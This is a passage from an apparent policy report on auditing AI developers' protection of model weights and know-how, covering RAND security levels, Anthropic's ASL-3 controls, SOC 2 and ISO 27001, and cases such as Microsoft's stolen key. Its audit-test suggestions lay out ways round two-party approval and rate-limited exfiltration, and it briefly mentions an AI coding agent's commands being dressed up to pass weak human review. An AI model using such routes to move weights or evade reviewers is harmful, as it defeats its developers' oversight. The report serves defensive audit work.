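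Other gaps would stop an auditor from reaching a verdict even on a well-run site. The draft sets no figure for how fast data may leave an enclave, and it does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Suitable chips may not be available in time, since manufacturers do not claim that current commercial designs resist physical attacks. Staff monitoring may also conflict with privacy law in California and Illinois. Until later versions settle these points, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same site.

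### Where developers stand

Some developers already use RAND's levels. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's capabilities. Security staff from other developers have helped with the SL5 draft, but this does not show that those developers meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, and note that the people they thank do not necessarily agree with everything in the draft.

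Outside estimates of developers' current security levels are rough. Many of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the two lowest levels. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, Miles Brundage judged that developers' gradual improvements would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expected soon. He added that some companies acknowledged this and were working towards better protection, while others were not aiming for it.

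Based on these statements, the leading developers may be at about SL2 or SL3. But the statements are general, none reports an inspection of a named company, and developers may have improved since then. SL5 still looks some years away, because the task force's own target is 2028 or 2029.

### Protecting know-how as well as weights

In July 2026, RAND extended its security scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A developer can lose these even if its weights are safe. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so stolen insights could save a rival years of work. Unlike weights, which a thief can use at once, insights are useful only to someone with the computers, data and staff to apply them, but that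 person can use them in one model after another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories used in the earlier work on weights. Most carry over from that work, but six are new, including questioning staff without their realising it, learning secrets from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The list and the ratings draw on input from 20 experts, interviews and published cases. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, such as employees who give too much away in conversation or at conferences.

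The matching insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) add further measures to those that protect weights. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, and the company may have to restrict travel and provide living quarters on site.

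A company may reasonably choose different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, so an audit opinion should name the asset as well as the level. Most of the losses described in the previous section, including Ding's chip designs and the discussions on OpenAI's internal forum, were of know-how, so a certificate for weight storage would have had little relevance to them. Protecting insights also requires different checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights can leak through a brief conversation, so the auditor would have to look at who knows what and why.

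### Can a company keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts said that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Brundage disagrees with the pessimists but sets out their case in detail. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's closely guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in an operation that reportedly cost about $1 billion. A company with rivals only months behind could also lose the lead it was trying to protect if strong security halved the speed of its research or drove researchers to a competitor. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many foreign researchers on whom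 American developers depend.

He replies by proposing a narrower goal. He expects most algorithmic secrets will be too costly to protect, but thinks companies can protect the weights of the most capable models, because the files are huge and almost nobody, even among researchers, needs to read them directly. A data centre could let approved questions and answers through while making it very hard for the weights to leave. He points to nuclear weapons and the private keys behind secure websites as assets that people have protected for decades while keeping them usable. Companies and governments could share the cost of developing the technology, and highly resourced teams would repeatedly run penetration tests on the result.

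The argument about size is the strongest part of the reply, because it does not depend on recognising the attacker. The comparisons are less convincing, because a private key is tiny and can stay in one device, whereas a developer has to spread its weights across many chips and use them constantly. Brundage also hopes to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. That would discourage a rival who could train a similar model, but a state without enough advanced chips could not do so at a reasonable price and might still pay for the theft.

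If the pessimists are right, nobody should certify that a company can withstand the attacks SL5 is meant to stop, because a company could adopt every measure on the list and still lose its weights to a state that made them a top priority. An auditor could confirm that the measures were in place and say which weaker attackers they would probably stop. This would still be useful, since most attackers are not running OC5 operations.

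If Brundage is right, an SL5 certificate could be meaningful, but only if it were narrow. It would cover the weights of particular models in particular data centres, exclude most know-how, and lapse without regular new tests. Even those tests could not reproduce an OC5 attack, since a red team with $10 million would have 1% of the OC5 budget. The auditor would therefore have to rely heavily on the system's design and on arguments that no route of attack had been missed. RAND's definitions allow for this uncertainty. Systems at the four lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A certificate should keep that wording, because a reader who sees only "SL5" is likely to assume a stronger guarantee.

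## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and its audits

The fullest public account of how a developer says it protects its weights comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. It includes a specific security claim that an auditor can test, the attackers the claim covers, many of the controls behind it and the company's plans for audits.

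The safeguards are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and requires stronger protection for models that could do more harm. ASL-3 includes a deployment standard to prevent misuse by customers and a security standard to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic applied both to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed either standard.

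### Which attackers the claim covers

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic wrote the standard and judges its own compliance. The standard does not define "highly" or "most" numerically, so the claim depends heavily on the list of attackers.

The ASL-3 standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some of Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to exploit unknown flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary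 access.

Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for weapons, since a major state already employs weapons experts, but it is less convincing when a state wants the model for economic or military advantage.

Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. An SL3 system should be able to stop attackers in RAND's OC3 class, which includes a single insider with access. Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes such an insider if their access extends to systems that process the weights. An audit that confirmed the ASL-3 claim would therefore not show that the company was at SL3.

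### Six routes and more than 100 controls

Anthropic considered six routes an attack could take and introduced more than 100 new controls to block them. The table pairs each route with some of the controls described in the 2025 account or in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The last column lists suggested tests.

| Route | Some of Anthropic's controls | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Only approved software can run; staff log in with physical security keys | Try to run a harmless unapproved program on a staff laptop |
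| Suppliers | Vetted hardware vendors; checks on outside software packages | Submit a harmless package with an invalid signature |
| Offices and staff | Layered office security; guest management | Remove a laptop by arrangement and time how soon it loses access |
| Cloud systems | Rules that stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the secure area | Try to copy a dummy weights file to outside storage |
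| Gaining more access once inside | Separate networks; two-party control; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Start from an account with no access to weights and try to gain it |
| Removing the data | Egress limits; alerts for unusual activity | Send dummy data out slowly through permitted connections |

An auditor can look for gaps in Anthropic's 2025 account by comparing it with the company's earlier plans. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to sweep its premises regularly for hidden surveillance devices and plant fake model weights as traps. The 2025 account mentions traps only in general terms and describes physical security briefly. Anthropic may well carry out the sweeps, but the auditor would want to see the records, especially given the recording device at OpenAI.

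Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". The standard had anticipated roughly 5–10%. If an auditor decided that one in 25 of those jobs was not a security job, the share would fall just below 5%. Even an undisputed figure would show only how much effort the company devotes to security, and a large security team can still overlook a way to steal the weights.

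A list of exceptions to Anthropic's security controls would be more useful. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large companies have some exceptions, for example because an old system cannot support a new login method. The auditor should find out which exceptions affect systems close to the weights, who approved them and when they expire, because even if a control covers 98% of machines, a thief may be able to get in through the other 2%.

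### Two-party control

Two-party control is a rule that one person's access to the weights needs a second person's approval. At Anthropic, the process has four steps:

1. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at that time.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

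A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs someone else's approval. The rule also makes theft by a single insider harder. In Nevo's example of fifty people, the chance of at least one disloyal person was about 64%. The chance of at least two is about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other and agree to work together. However, a disloyal employee could deceive an honest approver, so the benefit depends on how carefully approvers check requests.

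Anthropic has some evidence about careless approval from a different process. Its engineers use an AI coding agent that often has to ask a person before it runs a command. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Approving access to weights is rarer and more serious, so people may be more careful, but they could also stop paying attention if they see many routine requests.

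The auditor should start by listing every account that can read the weights, including software accounts and any emergency account that skips approval. The auditor should then compare the storage system's own access log with the approval records, since anyone who never asked for approval would not appear in those records.

Testers could then try to defeat each step. One could request access with a vague reason and see whether the approver asks questions. Another could try to approve their own request from a second account, or keep a connection open after permission has expired. An administrator working with the testers could try to add a friend to the list of approvers, because anyone who controls that list can control which requests are approved.

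The programs that serve customers have to load the weights constantly, and no one approves each use. An engineer who could change such a program might get around the rule by making it copy the weights elsewhere. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. An auditor should check whether Claude's review ever replaces the second person's. Testers could also submit a harmless change that copies a dummy file to see who stops it.

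### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The minimum time to steal the weights over the network is the file size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring it takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes | 1 terabyte compressed to a quarter |
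|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 28 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days | 23 days |

In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the middle column may be closest to its situation. Compressing the weights shortens the time in proportion to the reduction in size. A thief who can run software with access to the weights could compress them by storing each number less precisely, as developers do to make models cheaper to run, but the resulting model would be somewhat worse.

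The cap has to apply to all connections together, because ten connections limited to 1 megabit per second each would let a thief remove a terabyte in about 9 days instead of 93. It also has to leave room for legitimate data. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs a cap of at least 32 megabits per second, which is enough to remove a terabyte in just under three days. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off the customers and attract attention immediately, but one who used a tenth of it would need about 29 days and might go unnoticed.

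A low cap therefore helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it in time. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's main uploads, and a thief with that much time could remove six terabytes even at 1 megabit per second. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. This suggests that they were not yet that low. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing its staff to work out how data left its systems.

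An auditor should ask for that map of outgoing connections and compare it with the network measurements. Someone will occasionally need to raise the cap, for example to move a model to a new data centre, so the auditor should also check who can raise it and whether they always lower it afterwards.

For the main test, a red team would send out a large file of random data at different speeds, split across several connections, and record how much had left when the security team stopped it. If the security team stopped a 10-megabit-per-second transfer after six hours, a thief would have about 27 gigabytes, or 2.7% of a one-terabyte file. The testers should also send another 2.7% a week later to see whether the monitoring adds up the total over time. These tests would not show whether someone could carry the weights out of a building on a disk.

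### What the auditors have done

The standard required Anthropic to develop plans for auditing the design and implementation of its security programme, and to share the findings with its management. It set three expectations for the audits:

- independent validation of the company's analysis of threats and risks
- sampled checks of whether the controls work in operation
- regular, broad tests by outside red teams with a strong reputation in the industry

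These requirements are good because they cover both design and operating effectiveness and include simulated attacks. But as worded, Anthropic could meet them with plans that no one had yet carried out.

Anthropic says outside experts audited its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also says it consulted an outside partner on its threat analysis, used red team exercises to find gaps, and would continue to hire penetration testers. It lists certificates such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which cover general information security and required separate audits.

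The account does not describe anyone checking a sample of evidence that the new ASL-3 controls worked in practice. Anthropic had only just introduced many of them, so an auditor would have had little history to sample. A year and a half later, an auditor would have enough.

Anthropic does not name the auditors, list their suggestions or include their report in either the 2025 account or the description of weight security in its February 2026 Risk Report. As far as these documents show, no audit report on Anthropic's weight security is public. The details could help a thief, but the company could publish the auditor's name and the audit's scope, dates and overall opinion at much less risk. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether the auditors spent two days reading policies or three months trying to steal a dummy file.

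### The change to insider coverage

Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before announcing that it was in effect. The March 2025 version of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The next version, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

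The change greatly narrowed the claim. For example, the May version excluded theft by an engineer who can request access to the weights and sells them to criminals, with no state involved. The March version had not explicitly excluded this. All fifty people in Nevo's example would now be outside the claim. The timing also makes it hard to know whether Anthropic could have met the standard as it stood two weeks earlier.

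Anthropic did publish the change and record it in the policy's changelog. It promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, meaning those who cannot get access to systems that process the weights, and further protection as it prepared for higher security levels. In February 2026, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

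That admission makes the narrower claim more believable, but it also suggests that the March version may have promised more than Anthropic could deliver. Two-party control still applies to the excluded insiders, though Anthropic does not claim that it is enough to stop them. An auditor should still test how well it works against them and report the result separately from the verdict on ASL-3.

### Staff at cloud partners

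Anthropic's models also run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of these companies' technicians may be able to reach the machines that process the weights, and all three companies develop their own models. The standard does not make clear whether the claim covers theft by such a technician.

The technician could be read as a sophisticated insider, and therefore out of scope, because the definition depends on access and does not mention the employer. A technician who steals for a rival could also be read as part of a corporate espionage team, which is in scope. The second reading makes the claim much stronger, since Anthropic would be claiming protection against people it neither hires nor supervises.

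The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the criteria in a partner's environment. Anthropic says that partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including approval for access, protection against insider threats, logs and penetration tests. However, Anthropic does not claim that its own controls would stop an insider with access to the weights, so equivalent controls would not justify claiming that a partner could stop one.

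An auditor should ask Anthropic to state in writing which partner staff the claim covers, then check whether the contracts give Anthropic or its auditors the right to inspect the partner's access records and run tests. If they do, a tester could start from a technician's account at the partner and try to reach a dummy file. If they do not, the audit opinion should state prominently that it excludes the partner's systems. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which came through an outside vendor's systems, shows that such gaps can matter.

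### From fixed standards to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In principle, a failed security audit could therefore have stopped Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

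Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It drops fixed lists of controls for future levels as "overly rigid" and instead asks developers to argue that particular attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

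The argument about pace is weaker for weight security than for other risks, because whether a thief can steal Claude's weights depends on Anthropic's defences, whatever its rivals do. But a thief who found Claude too hard to steal might take a similar model from a less secure rival, so one company's security would reduce the overall danger less than it seems to.

A list can go out of date, and completing it does not prove that the weights are safe, as with RAND's benchmarks. But dropping the lists makes auditing harder, because an auditor can check a list item by item, whereas two competent auditors may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. A sensible compromise would be for the company to publish its argument and give the auditor a dated list of the controls the argument relies on.

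Anthropic still uses the ASL-3 label for current models and promises to keep their protections at least as strong as before. It now describes these protections in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover several dangers, including theft, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. The February report lists ten notable controls on weights, but for public safety, the published version omits one appendix and part of the description of two-party control.

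Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was still the current version on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. It requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions are met:

1. The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research.
2. The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

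The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026. If Anthropic concluded as part of that step that a model had crossed the research threshold, any heavily redacted report on that model would need an outside review.

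A review of a Risk Report is a much weaker check on weight security than an audit, although the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete version of the report, and can publish its criticisms. The reviewers assess the company's information and reasoning, and the policy does not require them to inspect permission settings or attempt a theft. The policy calls for expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from protecting a network. Anthropic may divide a report among several specialists and could give the security part to a security firm, but the policy does not require this. METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed one section of a Risk Report, which covered misalignment rather than theft.

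Anthropic also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report was published on time, but would not judge whether the controls it describes work.

### Isolated networks and data centres

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its planned security improvements. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. Missing a goal would mainly embarrass the company, but announcing the dates in advance still puts some pressure on it to meet them.

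Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, records that in April 2026 the company promised to produce by 15 May an inventory of the components it would need for its project on isolated networks, with early cost estimates. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more general improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

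On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow down work, and had given less attention to the accompanying physical security. It had also made the inventory and started using the controls. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which seems more optimistic than its view in May. The prototypes are useful evidence about design and the likely slowdown, but an auditor cannot yet treat them as protection for the weights that customers use.

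In the same update, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platform. It said this was because it is building its own data centres and running more of its work directly on physical machines, without a cloud company's software in between. Using its own sites could reduce its reliance on cloud partners' staff, but Anthropic would then have to vet the guards and technicians itself. An auditor would also need to visit the new sites.

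The new goals are part of a wider effort to strengthen Anthropic's security by 1 July 2027. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, although it says that security depends on the weakest link. Completing 90% of the list could still leave the weights exposed if the remaining 10% included an unguarded connection, so an auditor should check the unfinished items first.

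Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could help with the insiders its ASL-3 claim does not cover. An auditor could test the monitoring by having an employee imitate Ding's uploads.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Such a model would be an obvious target for a major state, and it could exist several months before Anthropic finishes its planned security improvements. For models that capable, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it does not promise to reach SL4 itself.

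## SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates

Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard itself, but it and OpenAI also hold two security credentials whose rules are set by outside organizations. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that meets it receives a certificate. Both are voluntary, and companies usually seek them because business customers want evidence that their data will be safe. Neither deals specifically with model weights.

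### How a company obtains them

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides which of the others to add. The criteria are broad enough that a company has to restrict access to protected information, for example, but decides how. The company describes the system it wants examined, lists its own controls and hires a licensed accounting firm to examine them.

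A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For each control, the auditor gets a list of the occasions when staff should have used it, picks a sample and looks for records that they did. If managers must approve every new account, the auditor might take 25 accounts created that year and look for 25 approvals. The report describes the tests and any exceptions. An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite a few exceptions, so a careful reader checks the exceptions as well as the opinion.

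ISO 27001 certifies a company's management system, the process it uses to identify security risks, decide how to treat them and check the results. The company sets the scope and assesses its own risks. It then compares its controls with the 93 listed in the standard and explains why it has included or left out each one. A certification body reviews the documents and checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between. In principle, a company can keep its certificate while accepting a serious risk, as long as the right manager accepted it through the proper procedure.

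| Question | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The AICPA writes the criteria, and the company chooses the controls | Two international standards bodies write it, and the company chooses the controls |
| Which attacker does it assume? | None in particular | None in particular |
| Who tests? | An accounting firm that the company chooses and pays | A certification body that the company chooses and pays |
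| What do they test? | The design of controls, and samples of records from the period | The management system, and a selection of controls |
| Who sees the result? | Usually customers and others who agree to keep it confidential | Usually anyone can see the certificate, but not the audit report |
| What follows a failure? | The report lists exceptions, and the auditor may give an unfavourable opinion | The company must correct serious failings, or the body can refuse or withdraw the certificate |

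Neither credential is tied to a particular kind of attacker, so neither can be converted into a RAND security level. A company could hold both and still be unable to stop a competent criminal gang.

Both arrangements include some supervision of the auditors. State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) notes that accounting firms undergo peer review and that national bodies accredit those who issue ISO 27001 certificates. It contrasts this with AI developers, who rate the dangers of their own models using rules they wrote. The comparison is fair, but the article overstates the accounting firm's independence when it claims that the firm has no stake in the result. The audited company pays the firm and can hire a different one next year.

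### What the certificates cover at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. The latest report includes every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. Customers with an account can read it, and anyone can view the ISO 27001 certificate. The recording device in OpenAI's conference room appeared about three months after the period ended, so the report doesn't show how well the company was guarding its offices by then.

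OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products in scope as of 28 July, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer API and the coding assistant Codex. It has no entry for stored weights or training systems, but OpenAI also says that an auditor evaluated the infrastructure supporting the listed products. Because that infrastructure runs the models, it probably holds working copies of the weights, and a control such as a strict login check would protect them along with customers' data. The list gives no reason to think that the audit covered models still in training or not yet released, which may be the ones a thief wants most.

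According to *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, from the government software vendor Carahsoft, SOC 2 auditors assessed Anthropic's production environment, where Claude answers customers. Anthropic describes its controls on weights separately from its certificates, so its public statements also don't show whether the auditors tested weight storage. A customer with access to the full SOC 2 report could check its system description for weight storage.

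A developer could use SOC 2 to give better assurance about weights. It could put its weight stores and training systems in scope, list two-party control and egress limits among its controls, and have the auditor test them over a year. There may be little demand for this, since customers who ask for a SOC 2 report mostly want to know about their own data. OpenAI's *Security Measures*, part of its contract terms, promises customers yearly outside audits and yearly penetration tests of "the Services". Customers have less reason to bargain for tests of a research cluster they never use, even though the public could suffer if someone stole a model from it.

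### How much a clean sample proves

Even with the right systems in scope, a SOC 2 auditor relies heavily on samples. If 2% of a company's access grants break its approval rule, a random sample of 25 will miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.98^25).

The same arithmetic shows what a clean sample can rule out. If 5% of grants broke the rule, a sample of 59 would contain no breaches only 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, of the time. An auditor who finds 59 grants in order can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. Lower rates require much larger samples:

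| Grants sampled, all in order | Chance of this result if 2% break the rule | Failure rate the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | Above about 11% |
| 59 | 30% | Above about 5% |
| 299 | 0.2% | Above about 1% |
| 2,995 | Practically zero | Above about 0.1% |

Even a low failure rate can leave a thief a way in. A company that makes 2,000 access grants a year and gets 99% of them right still makes 20 improper ones. If each of those had an independent 1 in 50 chance of letting a thief in, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one did.

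Auditors sample at random, so they can also miss a rare weakness that a competent intruder would look for, such as an emergency account that skips approval. If there is one such account among 10,000, a random sample of 25 would include it in about one audit in 400.

An auditor checking who has access to model weights can often avoid sampling, because checking all 20 people allowed to copy the weights under RAND's SL3 is less work than checking 25 randomly chosen accounts across the company.

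### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft's systems used the key to sign tokens, which are digital passes showing that a user has logged in, so the group could make its own tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

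Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a software flaw unknown to Microsoft, it also opened business and government mailboxes.

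The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its own staff had built. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and did not have the logs to find out.

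Microsoft's cloud services, including its business email service, Exchange Online, had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates at the time. An auditor could have found the old key quickly by listing the active keys with their dates. But a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls the company lists for the system it describes. Microsoft's newer business login system replaced its keys automatically, so an auditor who tested only that system would have found the control working. A customer reading a certificate for Exchange Online had no way to know that the security of its mailboxes also depended on an older consumer system.

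The software flaw would have been harder to find, because login records would have looked normal until the group began using the key. With Microsoft's permission, a tester could have found the flaw by trying to open a business mailbox with a consumer key. But someone would have had to think of that attack in advance, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 guarantees that anyone will.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the US government's security requirements did not consistently include good practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. It did not assess SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but both leave more decisions to the company than the government's requirements do, so they probably have the same gap. The Board asked NIST to improve its catalogue of controls, which the draft SL5 standard builds on. It also recommended that the US cybersecurity agency check each year which of the recommended practices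 the major cloud companies follow, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

The theft shows that a company with both certificates can lose one of its most important secrets without noticing. The certificates may still be useful, since nobody knows how many other thefts the certified controls prevented.

The hackers had to use the key on Microsoft's services, where a customer could see unusual activity, and Microsoft made the key useless by cancelling it. A developer whose weights are stolen has neither advantage, so it depends more on its own logs. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. A similar rule for weights would be easy to audit.

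### The allegations against Delve

Honest audits can miss problems, as in Microsoft's case, but some audits may not be honest. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of writing auditors' tests and conclusions before any review had taken place (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Audit firms then allegedly signed them with little checking. Delve also allegedly gave clients minutes of board meetings that never happened.

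DeepDelver describes buying the service for $6,000, down from an opening price of $15,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even the full $6,000 would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the company received only a vulnerability scan, but Delve also claimed a penetration test on the public security page it generated for the company.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusations. The company says it only organises the evidence, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports. It attributes the similarities between reports to the common standards behind them, and says its documents are templates for customers to edit. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The Tech also reports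 that Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

Delve later removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered free re-audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of an April TechCrunch article. One founder said Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. These concessions support the complaint that some auditors were poor, but not the more serious charge of fabricated evidence. The reports from that spring mention no ruling by a court or regulator. DeepDelver is an anonymous and clearly angry former client.

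DeepDelver admits that their company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, since correcting them would have taken too long. This admission is easier to believe than DeepDelver's claims about Delve, because it is embarrassing. Whatever Delve did, this client wanted the credential quickly, and the customers who would rely on it had no part in the process.

Delve's best-known clients, such as the coding start-up Lovable, build products with AI but are not frontier developers. The allegations still matter to frontier developers because some of their many suppliers could be among the more than 1,700 customers Delve says it has. IANS, a security research firm, warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal liability. A developer that accepts a supplier's SOC 2 report should at least check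 who signed it and whether the tests match the supplier's actual systems. If the supplier's staff or software can get near the weights, the developer would be safer running its own tests.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

There is little good evidence on whether certification reduces breaches. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* is weak evidence because PECB is in the certification business and certified companies were rare, numbering only about 24,000 worldwide in 2014 by PECB's own figures. If 2% of the companies large enough to appear on such a list were certified, and certification made no difference, a list of 20 breaches would include no certified company about 67% of the time.

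In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024, and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of ISO 27001 most relevant to preventing breaches. This may help an auditor decide where to look first. But the sample includes only organisations that were breached, so it cannot show how often certified organisations suffer breaches.

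Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) asked 125 certified German companies about their motives for certification and the effects they had noticed, but included no uncertified companies for comparison. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (Shoraka, 2011) found that share prices did not react when companies announced their certification, and did not react differently to breaches at certified and uncertified companies. This suggests that investors learned little from the certificate, though they may have misjudged its value.

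A better study would follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones for several years and count the breaches in each group. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so the researchers would have to correct for this or the certificate would look more effective than it is. The certificate could also look less effective than it is, because certified companies might have better monitoring and so discover and report breaches that others never notice. Even a clear result would mostly concern ordinary criminals stealing customer data, so it would be weak evidence about a state trying to steal weights.

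## The 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits and its assurance levels

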